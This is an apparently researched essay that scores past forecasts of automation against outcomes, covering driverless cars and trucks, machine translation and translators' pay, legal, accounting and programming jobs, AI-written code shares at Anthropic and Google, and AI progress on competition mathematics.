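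In August 2016 Ford announced that it intended to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years (Durbin 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Its press release promised a "high-volume" vehicle for ride sharing (reprinted in Electrek 2016). This was a plan rather than a forecast, but Ford missed it even though it controlled the budget. In October 2022 it gave up on Argo AI, which it had been funding to write the software. In September 2025 Amazon's subsidiary Zoox began carrying the public in Las Vegas in cars without steering wheels.

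The boldest forecasts came a month after Ford's, from John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft. In *The Third Transportation Revolution*, he wrote that driverless cars "will provide the majority of Lyft rides" within five years. He expected them to provide all of Lyft's rides within ten years, according to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016). He also thought private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lyft president predicts a driverless future, says Tesla has it all wrong* (2016).

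These forecasts are about adoption, and all three deadlines have passed. In 2021, the year driverless cars were supposed to provide most of its rides, Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota. Lyft provided about 16 million rides a week in 2024. Waymo, the largest American operator, now provides a little over half a million a week, which would be about 3 percent of Lyft's 2024 total even if all of them were Lyft rides. More than nine in ten American households still have a car. If Zimmer's "will" meant 90 percent confidence, each of the three forecasts gets a Brier score of 0.81.

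In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the following year. Tesla's robotaxi service started in June 2025, with a small number of cars in Austin and an employee in the front passenger seat of each.

Sceptics at the time forecast fairly well. In *The Glass Cage*, which Farnam Street excerpts, Nicholas Carr accepted that Google's self-driving car had moved the limits of automation but called the company's plan to have such cars on sale by the end of the decade "probably wishful thinking". His reasons included the $80,000 price of the roof-mounted laser and the question of who would be liable for a crash. He also doubted that the cars could cope with detours and the hand signals of police officers and road workers.

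### Waymo in 2026

That last doubt was justified. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", because three had driven into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in May had led Waymo to suspend its freeway rides until late July, and it has now suspended them nationwide again.

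Roadworks and police officers also made the Google car of 2014 hand control back to a human. Autor noted at the time that some researchers suspected machine learning would get things right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions. That still describes the problem on freeways after twelve years of progress.

Elsewhere the cars do well. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, and Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the software has changed so often that old miles are an uncertain guide to the present cars. But the reduction is so large that the cars would still have fewer of these crashes even if the estimate were well off. On city streets in the areas it serves, Waymo can do a taxi driver's driving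 at least as safely as a person can, although Reimer objects to calling the cars autonomous because remote staff help when one gets stuck.

Waymo still operates in only a few areas. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13, five of which had freeway rides before the pause. Half a million rides a week would take about 6,000 full-time drivers, if each completed two rides an hour for 40 hours a week.

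That is too few to show up in national employment figures, which are poor for this occupation anyway. The US Labor Department estimated that there were about 305,000 taxi drivers, ride-hailing drivers and chauffeurs in 2016 and 370,000 in 2018. Later totals are hard to compare with these because new occupational codes split the group and the pandemic reduced demand for rides. Many ride-hailing drivers also work part-time and may not report driving as their job. Waymo could therefore be taking a lot of work from drivers in San Francisco or Phoenix without it showing in these figures.

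### Truck drivers

A week after its article on Zimmer, the Los Angeles Times warned in a headline that robots could replace 1.7 million American truckers in the next decade, which ended in September 2026. That figure was the usual count of all American heavy-truck drivers. By 2024, the number had risen by about a fifth, to more than 2 million, according to US government surveys.

Gittleman and Monaco (2020) concluded in *Truck-Driving Jobs* that such warnings were overstated. They argued that reporters counted too many people as truck drivers and that drivers also do other work, such as securing loads and dealing with customers. They also argued that long motorway journeys would be much easier to automate than local deliveries, which employ more people. Their argument was sound, but nobody has tested it properly because there are hardly any driverless trucks.

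Aurora, which Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, launched the first regular driverless freight service on American highways in May 2025, between Dallas and Houston. It had aimed to start in 2023. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though the software continued to do the driving. By that autumn Aurora's trucks had covered about 100,000 miles without a human driving, roughly what one long-haul driver covers in a year.

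In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, estimated that driverless trucks could make up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million driving jobs in the United States and Europe redundant by 2030. That forecast is still open, but Aurora and other driverless truck companies would have to expand extraordinarily fast for it to come true.

### Translation: "five, perhaps three years"

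On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations within seconds. The program, which IBM had built with Georgetown University, had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. One rule swapped two words, so that the Russian for "general major" came out as "major general". Others determined which of two possible meanings a word had from a code attached to the word before or after it.

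Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machine translation might well be an accomplished fact in "important functional areas". The demonstration could not support this prediction. The team had chosen the sentences to suit the program, and six rules that work on 250 words are a poor basis for estimating how many a whole language needs.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had earlier worked full-time on machine translation, explained in 1960 why more rules would not be enough. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a computer would need an encyclopedia's worth of facts about the world to choose the right word in another language, and he thought the idea of supplying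 them was absurd. His argument closely resembles the one about the left turn, but he was more certain of it than Levy and Murnane were of theirs.

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which US government research funders had set up, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and thought the country had enough translators. A physicist who had tried correcting machine output told the committee that this took at least as long as translating from scratch. American funding for the field then mostly stopped for more than a decade.

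The ALPAC report was a better forecast than its reputation suggests. It was right that useful machine translation was not imminent. The best-known early success, a Canadian system for translating weather bulletins, went into daily use in 1977, and it worked because the bulletins use few words and constructions. The committee did not say that machine translation was impossible. People who took the report to mean that were wrong, as was Bar-Hillel.

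Learning from examples solved the problem here too. From about 1990, researchers at IBM used the Canadian parliament's English and French records to estimate which words and phrases in the two languages correspond. Google Translate opened to the public in 2006 and began switching to neural networks in 2016. In 2017, Google researchers introduced a network design called the transformer, which they first tested on translation. A transformer calculates how much every other word in the text should affect its interpretation of each word. In Bar-Hillel's story, "toy" and "box" can therefore lead the program to interpret "pen" as "playpen". The program has learned a great many such associations from text, without an encyclopedia to consult.

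Much of that text came from translators. They used translation memories to avoid translating the same sentence twice, and *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) explains that these memories stored each original beside its translation in a form a machine could learn from.

In 2018 Microsoft reported that its system matched professional translators on Chinese news stories. Other researchers found that raters still preferred the human versions when they read whole articles instead of separate sentences. Language models have since narrowed that gap, though literary work and languages with little text online remain harder. Dostert's forecast was about 47 to 59 years too early if it counts as fulfilled once ordinary people could get a usable translation between major languages, which happened sometime between 2006 and 2016.

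### Translators' work and pay

For a long time, good machine translation did not seem to harm translators. The OECD reports that the number of language professionals in the United States almost tripled in twenty years, and that advances in machine translation did not replace them between 2015 and 2019. Translator employment grew strongly from 2008 to 2018, when many people expected it to fall. Michigan Public (June 2024) could still report that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived".

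But a growing profession can still be losing work to machines. In a 2025 study, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate was released as an app. Translator employment did worse where people used it more. Because this pattern could have another cause, they also used an instrumental variable, which affects how much people use machine translation but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. As a check, they repeated the analysis on cases where machine translation should have had no effect. Frey estimates that machine translation led to about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been. That is a large effect, since fewer than 80,000 people in the country worked as translators or interpreters in 2023, but a simple headcount would not show it.

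Freelance translators lost work sooner. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* uses Google's switch to neural networks in 2016 and 2017 as a natural experiment. It compares changes in translation work on a large online marketplace with changes in work that the switch did not affect, and finds that the number of translation jobs fell, both in total and for individual translators. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar study, which found that freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release.

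The most recent figures are worse. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, reports that translators and interpreters' share of US employment has fallen almost 20 percent from its peak, and that their typical pay is now consistently below the national average for the first time. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The employment data leave out freelancers, who have probably done worse. They also include interpreters, who work with speech, often in courts and hospitals, so translators alone may have lost more than the combined figure shows. But the decline began about five years ago, before ChatGPT, so language models can't explain all of it.

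Many translators who still have work now do post-editing, in which an agency runs a text through a machine and pays a translator to correct the result. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made the change. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, finds careful post-editing two or three times harder than translating, much as the physicist told ALPAC in the 1960s. Unlike in the 1960s, machine output is now good enough for agencies to insist on using it, and some have begun to skip the human check altogether.

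The losses are uneven. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) finds that the cheaper parts of the market are under threat, while demand for excellent translators continues. In interviews for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), one translator said the market in Egypt for translating academic manuscripts into English was disappearing. An in-house translator said outside agencies had started sending text that was recognisably AI-generated.

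### Which part of each forecast was wrong

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Deadline | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dostert, 1954: machines translate in important areas | Capability | 1957–1959 | About 47 to 59 years too early |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: a computer can't use context as a reader does | Capability | Never | Wrong by the late 2010s |
| ALPAC, 1966: no immediate or predictable prospect | Capability | None | Right for at least ten years |
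| Levy and Murnane, 2004: computers can't easily replace drivers | Capability | None | Too late, if meant to hold beyond 2020 |
| Brin, 2012: people will experience driverless cars | Capability | 2017 | None, or three years too early |
| Urmson, 2015: a driverless car for sale | Capability and adoption | 2019 | At least six years too early |
| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides are driverless | Adoption | 2021 | At least five years too early |
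| Los Angeles Times headline, 2016: robots could replace 1.7 million truckers | Displacement | 2026 | Wrong; the number rose |

For driving, the optimists were much closer on capability than on adoption. Brin's forecast was off by at most three years, but given Waymo's present size, the majority Zimmer predicted is still a long way off. For translation, the large error was in capability. Once the software was good, clients adopted it quickly, and translators lost work and pay within a few years.

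The difference arose largely because translation software is easier to deploy than self-driving cars. An agency can start using a better translation program the day it comes out, without a permit, and a mistake in a subtitle rarely injures anyone. Waymo has to buy and maintain a car for every few dozen rides a day, and a state can bar its cars from freeways overnight. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 at least got the order right, with median forecasts of 2024 for translation and 2027 for truck driving.

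## Lawyers, accountants and programmers

Lawyers, accountants and programmers work mostly with words and numbers, so employers can give parts of their work to software about as easily as translation agencies can give it parts of translators' work. People have predicted since the 1950s that one or another of these occupations would shrink. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts employment in hundreds of occupations, and its forecasts are a useful baseline for judging those predictions. In 2012 it expected all six occupations below to grow between 2010 and 2020.

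| Occupation | Jobs in 2010 | Forecast change by 2020 | Actual change by 2020 | Actual change by 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers | 728,000 | +10% | +10% | +18% |
| Paralegals | 256,000 | +18% | +35% | +43% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,217,000 | +16% | +14% | +28% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,898,000 | +14% | about −15% | about −12% |
| Computer programmers | 363,000 | +12% | −49% | −62% |
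| Software developers | 913,000 | +30% | about +80% | about +85% |

The Bureau's forecasts were almost exactly right for lawyers and close for accountants, but it predicted growth for bookkeeping clerks and programmers, and both occupations shrank. The pandemic does not explain these two errors, because employment in both occupations was already well below its 2010 level in 2019. The figures for programmers and developers are approximate because the job codes changed in 2018.

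### Lawyers

In his 2008 book *The End of Lawyers?*, Richard Susskind, a British writer and adviser on legal technology, expected technology and standardised services to erode the jobs of many traditional lawyers, and often to eliminate them, but also expected new kinds of legal job to appear. People often credit him with predicting the end of lawyers, but the book's title is a question. He did not say how many jobs would go or by when.

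Some of Susskind's other forecasts are easier to check. In *The Future of Law* (1996), he predicted that lawyers and clients would communicate mainly by e-mail, which was true within about a decade. *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013) forecast more change in the next two decades than in the previous two centuries. The deadline for that forecast is 2033, but there is no obvious way to measure the change.

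Susskind thinks technology can replace lawyers. In Legal Futures' *Susskind*, he argues that clients want outcomes, and that technology should deliver these in new ways instead of just automating the old ones. If he is right, demand for lawyers could fall even without machines that can do a lawyer's work. For example, a website that settles small disputes before anyone sues would leave less work for lawyers.

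#### Software that searches documents

The forecasts of 2011 were about a much narrower task, finding the documents relevant to a lawsuit. American lawsuits have a stage called discovery, in which each side has to hand over these documents, and large firms used to pay many junior lawyers and paralegals to find them. Markoff (2011), in *Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software*, compared a 1978 case, in which examining six million documents cost more than $2.2 million, with a recent one in which software helped analyse 1.5 million for under $100,000. The cost per document fell from about 37 cents to less than 7, a drop of roughly 95 percent after inflation.

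In 2011, Mike Lynch, founder of the search company Autonomy, estimated that one lawyer could do document work that had once taken 500, and thought American law would probably employ fewer people. That September, Slate's *Will Robots Steal Your Job?* warned that software could "kill lawyers".

The better programs of the time learned from examples. Lawyers marked a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant. The program found words and patterns that separated the two groups, then ranked the remaining documents so that people could read only those most likely to be relevant. In a 2011 study, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that this method could work at least as well as having people read everything, while requiring them to read only about 2 percent of the documents. That would let one reader do the work of 50, a tenth of Lynch's figure.

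Courts were slower to accept the method. A reader who knew the field commented on Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011) that everyone was nervously waiting for guidance from judges, and a federal judge in New York first approved the method in 2012. The litigator Bennett Borden said in the ABA Journal's *Still Searching* that the software would certainly mean fewer people but would not end human review.

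Although Borden was probably right about discovery, Lynch was wrong about the profession. The number of American lawyers grew 18 percent from 2010 to 2023, while the population grew about 8 percent. The number of paralegals, who did much of the old document work, grew even faster. Only the number of legal secretaries fell, from more than 200,000 to roughly 160,000.

Total employment could hide losses among junior lawyers, whom the articles were mainly about. But the National Association for Law Placement found that about 86 percent of the class of 2011 had jobs of some kind nine months after graduating, and more than 93 percent of the class of 2024 did after ten months. The later class's smaller size helped, but there is no sign that employers had stopped needing new lawyers.

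New lawyers were having great trouble finding work in 2012, which might have made the forecasts look right. The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, mainly blamed the recession and law schools that had recruited too many students. He thought better software might make things worse for young lawyers, or might make lawsuits so cheap that people would file many more.

Liberman also quoted a forecast from Markoff's article of what computers would be able to do, and it has held up well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell said that over the next ten years computers would go from not understanding language to understanding "quite a bit" about it. In 2020, a year before that period ended, OpenAI released GPT-3, which could summarise a passage and answer questions about it.

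#### Deloitte's 114,000 jobs

According to Legal IT Insider's *Deloitte Insight*, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte forecast in 2016 that 114,000 legal jobs in the United Kingdom, 39 percent of the total, had a "high chance" of being automated in the next twenty years, or by 2036.

Retellings soon made the forecast stronger. Canadian Lawyer's *Associate-level work to be automated* (2016) described it as predicting the "elimination" of 39 percent of jobs. A later Deloitte brochure called the jobs "likely to be automated". Logue, in *Civil Needs Unmet*, moved the deadline to about 2020, apparently confusing it with the "tipping point" that Deloitte had predicted for law firms around that year. Judged by Logue's deadline, the forecast would be a clear failure, but the original deadline is sixteen years later.

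There is little sign of the losses so far. If the 114,000 jobs were disappearing at a steady rate, about 57,000 would be gone by now. Instead, the number of solicitors with practising certificates in England and Wales rose from about 136,000 in 2016 to more than 150,000 in 2023. That count leaves out support staff, who may be more vulnerable. Canadian Lawyer reports that Britain had already lost about 30,000 legal secretarial jobs in the fifteen years before the forecast.

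Deloitte also expected the legal profession to be "radically different in 10 years", according to Legal Futures' *Law firms that fail to change “no longer sustainable” after 2020*. Those 10 years ended in early 2026. Language models have changed how lawyers research and draft, but this forecast is about as hard to score as Susskind's because "radically" is open to interpretation.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, worded its forecast more carefully. According to the Law Gazette, it estimated that faster productivity growth could leave the sector with 67,000 fewer full-time jobs in 2038 than it would otherwise have, a reduction of 20 percent. Those figures imply that about 268,000 jobs would remain, only 8 percent fewer than the 291,000 in 2016. The society's president also expected growing demand to offset the loss.

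### Accountants and bookkeepers

Markoff also mentioned that software was starting to do some of tax accountants' tasks. TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* (2011) reprinted part of his article under the heading "Software Is Replacing Lawyers, Accountants", which turned a claim about some tasks into a claim that accountants were being replaced. Two years later Frey and Osborne rated the jobs of accountants and bookkeeping clerks as very likely to be automated.

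Between 2010 and 2023, the United States gained about 345,000 accountants and auditors and lost more than 200,000 bookkeeping clerks, so combined employment in the two occupations grew only modestly. A forecast that software would shrink "accounting" would have been right only about the clerks.

The most likely explanation is that the clerks' main task was easier to automate. A clerk records transactions, assigns them to categories and checks that the totals match the bank's. Accounting programs now import transactions from the bank and suggest a category for each, so one clerk can keep the books of many more businesses. Accountants use the same records to prepare tax returns, audit companies and advise clients, and those services are no less useful when the records cost less to produce.

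This divergence also predates AI. In 2015 the radio programme Planet Money reported that since 1980, shortly after the first electronic spreadsheet went on sale, the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks and gained about 600,000 accountants. Herbert Simon correctly predicted in 1960 that there would be relatively fewer bookkeepers, but stenographers, whom he expected to increase, declined even more.

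### Programming without programmers

Forecasts that programmers would automate themselves out of work are nearly as old as programming. IBM wrote in a 1954 report that FORTRAN, which became one of the first widely used programming languages, should virtually eliminate coding and debugging. Until then, most programmers wrote out each instruction to the machine. With FORTRAN they could write something close to ordinary algebra, and a program called a compiler would translate it into instructions. People called this "automatic programming".

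The prediction came true in the 1954 sense of "coding", since compilers and similar programs now produce practically all the instructions that computers execute. But programmers moved on to writing in the new languages, and they still had plenty of debugging to do.

Simon was more explicit in 1960, when he wrote that the programming occupation was far more likely to become extinct, as computers learned to program themselves, than to become all-powerful. This is a weak forecast because it only compares two outcomes, both of which could be unlikely. Neither had happened by 1985, the year his essay was about.

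James Martin, a British consultant and author on computing, published *Application Development Without Programmers* in the early 1980s. He was worried about a shortage of programmers, although the title suggests that they would soon be out of work. He argued that the number of programmers per computer was falling so fast that most computers would have to be used at least partly without them. He expected office workers to build their own applications, using tools that let them describe the report or calculation they wanted instead of the steps to produce it.

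Martin's forecast was largely right about adoption. Millions of people who never thought of themselves as programmers built spreadsheets full of formulas. In 2005 Christopher Scaffidi, Mary Shaw and Brad Myers estimated that by 2012 more than 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. Martin did not quite claim that programmers would be displaced, a forecast that would have failed badly. The number of programmers and systems analysts in US surveys rose from about 720,000 in 1983 to 2.5 million in 2000, although the categories were broad.

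### Amodei's 90 percent

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it. He was answering a question about jobs, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He said programmers would still have to decide what an application should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as people had to do some of the work, but he thought it would eventually take over those parts too.

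So the first deadline was September 2025. Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and the verdict depends heavily on that.

The forecast came true late at Anthropic. That September, Amodei said Claude, the company's AI, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told the software executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of its customers. When Benioff asked whether this covered all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, quotes these remarks. Redwood, which had also talked privately to Anthropic employees, put the average at more like 50 percent of merged code, meaning code that becomes part of the company's shared software. The figure would have been closer to 90 percent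 if it had included scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also says that the 90 percent Anthropic's leaders had mentioned included scripts and experimental code. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, Anthropic disclosed in a filing before its stock market listing that Claude had written over 90 percent of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. This is better evidence than an interview because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors in such a filing. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, the forecast was about eight to twelve months too early.

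The evidence from leading labs in general is less complete. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026) reported in January that some of the best-known engineers at both companies had stopped writing code themselves. One of them, Boris Cherny, runs Anthropic's own coding product, so he is not a typical engineer. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives Google's company-wide share as 50 percent in the fall of 2025 and 75 percent by April 2026. Google's share was therefore far below 90 percent at the deadline and still below it seven months later.

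The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code was wrong for the industry as a whole, and still is. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI had written only 20 to 25 percent of the code in finished products. That estimate is weak evidence because it is a chatbot's summary of surveys, but the surveys themselves also found shares far below 90 percent. Developers surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its figure from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. As EconoTimes points out, nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

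| Whose code | Share near the deadline | Latest share | Verdict on 90 percent by September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | About 50% of merged code (Redwood Research) | Over 90%, September 2026 (金融界) | 8 to 12 months too early |
| Google | 50%, fall 2025 (EconoTimes) | 75%, April 2026 (EconoTimes) | At least 7 months too early |
| All developers | 42%, including assisted code (EconoTimes) | 47%, 2026 survey (Cross) | Still far from true |

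Amodei's answer was about coding as an occupation, so "the code" most naturally means code in general. Redwood charitably took the phrase to mean code at Anthropic and still concluded that the prediction had failed. It interpreted Amodei as about 65 percent confident in the six-month deadline, which gives a Brier score of 0.42 on any of the three readings. Redwood's own estimate, that reaching 90 percent at Anthropic would take 9 to 15 months, was better, though perhaps also slightly too early.

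Amodei's forecast had a small error at Anthropic compared with other automation forecasts. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two. The error for the whole industry could be much larger. In 2025, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, forecast that AI would generate 95 percent of all code by 2030, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

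### How much more software?

A compiler writes nearly all of a program's machine instructions, but much of the programmer's work remains. Similarly, the share of code that AI writes can overstate how much of the work it has automated, and Anthropic's own figures show that the gap can be large.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In an internal poll in March, the median researcher estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company also thought was somewhat too high. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites a company document that put the speed-up of Anthropic's overall research and development "well short of" twofold. METR suggests several reasons for the gap, including that AI may use more than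 twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and that it may speed people up more than twentyfold on minor code worth only 5 to 20 percent as much per line as ordinary code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more careful evidence from a mid-sized software firm. The firm's chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The paper uses records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 before the announcement to 44.3 in the final month, so the firm reached its target after ten months. By then AI was writing about 90 percent of pull requests.

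AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, relative to coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. However, productive people may use AI more in the first place.

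The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra changes were not just the same work split into smaller pieces. The firm did not have to undo a larger share of them, either. But the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect, because this one was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending.

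More changes to the code need not mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each new user of AI tools with someone similarly active a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, increased their output by very different amounts depending on what one counts:

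| What the researchers counted | Output after adoption, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, because somebody still has to review the code and prepare each release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *A* is the amount of code and *H* is human effort. If both start at 1 and *A* rises to 2.8 while *H* stays the same, output rises to only 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26.

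The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025 in most of the large app stores the researchers examined, but total use of new apps has not. This could mean that many of the new apps are poor or that people haven't found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI may have been more useful. But *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found similar bottlenecks inside 718 firms. AI agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the gains did not fully carry through to output or employment.

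### Programmers' jobs, especially for the young

The government's count of computer programmers fell by 62 percent between 2010 and 2023, but this doesn't show that AI ended the occupation. Four-fifths of the decline had happened by 2020, before the first widely used AI coding assistant went on sale. The category also covers mostly people who turn someone else's design into code. Software developers, who do the designing as well, outnumber them by about twelve to one, and their number nearly doubled over the same period.

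Amodei did not forecast an immediate drop in that total. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he said in late 2025 that a company would usually need just as many engineers, and perhaps more, if Claude wrote 90 percent of the code. He complained that people thought his prediction was wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers.

Young programmers have done worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 across age groups and across occupations with different exposure to AI. It compared workers within the same firm to allow for firms that were doing badly overall. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative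 to the least exposed, or 16 percent in a later version of the paper. Employment of software developers of that age fell by nearly 20 percent, while demand for experienced engineers held steady, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*.

Critics have mostly objected to the explanation. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, and firms that are cutting back often stop hiring beginners first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms and computing occupations. Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the overall mix of occupations was not changing unusually fast, though a drop among young workers in some occupations could easily be too small to show up in that measure. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie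 Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in exposed occupations through 2024.

The timing suggests that AI doing the work of young programmers was not the only cause of the fall in their employment. Their employment had already been falling for two years by February 2025, and before then Claude wrote only a few percent of merged code even at Anthropic. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but interest rates and earlier overhiring probably caused much of the initial decline.

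They are a less convincing explanation for a gap that persists, and the gap in Dominski and colleagues' data persists up to June 2026. Amodei has also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs, but the period he gave runs until 2030.

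## Mathematicians, writers and artists: abilities that came sooner than forecast

Amodei expected AI to write nearly all code a little sooner than it did, even at his own company. Most forecasts about mathematics made the opposite error. Numerical forecasts from 2021 had AI improving at competition problems much more slowly than it did, and as late as August 2026 well-informed writers doubted that it was anywhere near the level of a good research mathematician. In 2013, Frey and Osborne rated writers and artists among the American workers safest from automation, about nine years before chatbots could write a passable poem.

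### Competition mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. The best program at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022, 21 percent a year later and 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

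On 30 June 2022 Google released a model that solved 50.3 percent of the problems. In one year AI had made the progress that forecasters expected to take almost four. They were also overconfident, because the result was far outside the range they had given a 90 percent chance.

The forecasters have some excuse, because the average payout was only about $20 per question and the website limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a prediction about 2026 with no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that AI would score above 50.3 percent by then.

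The 2022 result depended heavily on the deadline. A day earlier, the best program solved about 7 percent, so the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked too optimistic. But later results clearly show that the forecasts were too low. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, and by early 2025 models were solving about 97 percent of a 500-problem subset.

#### The odds on an Olympiad gold medal

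The International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for high-school students, sets six problems that require proofs. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI risk researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ. They chose whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Metaculus gave about 8 percent at the time, with a median date of 2039.

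In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. A commenter initially doubted that OpenAI's result met the standards of the bet, but Christiano later confirmed that the answer was yes.

If we take Christiano's forecast as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as 16 percent, their Brier scores are (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85 and (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have got for saying 50 percent. One event is weak evidence about either man's calibration. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have scored 0.006 and Yudkowsky 0.03.

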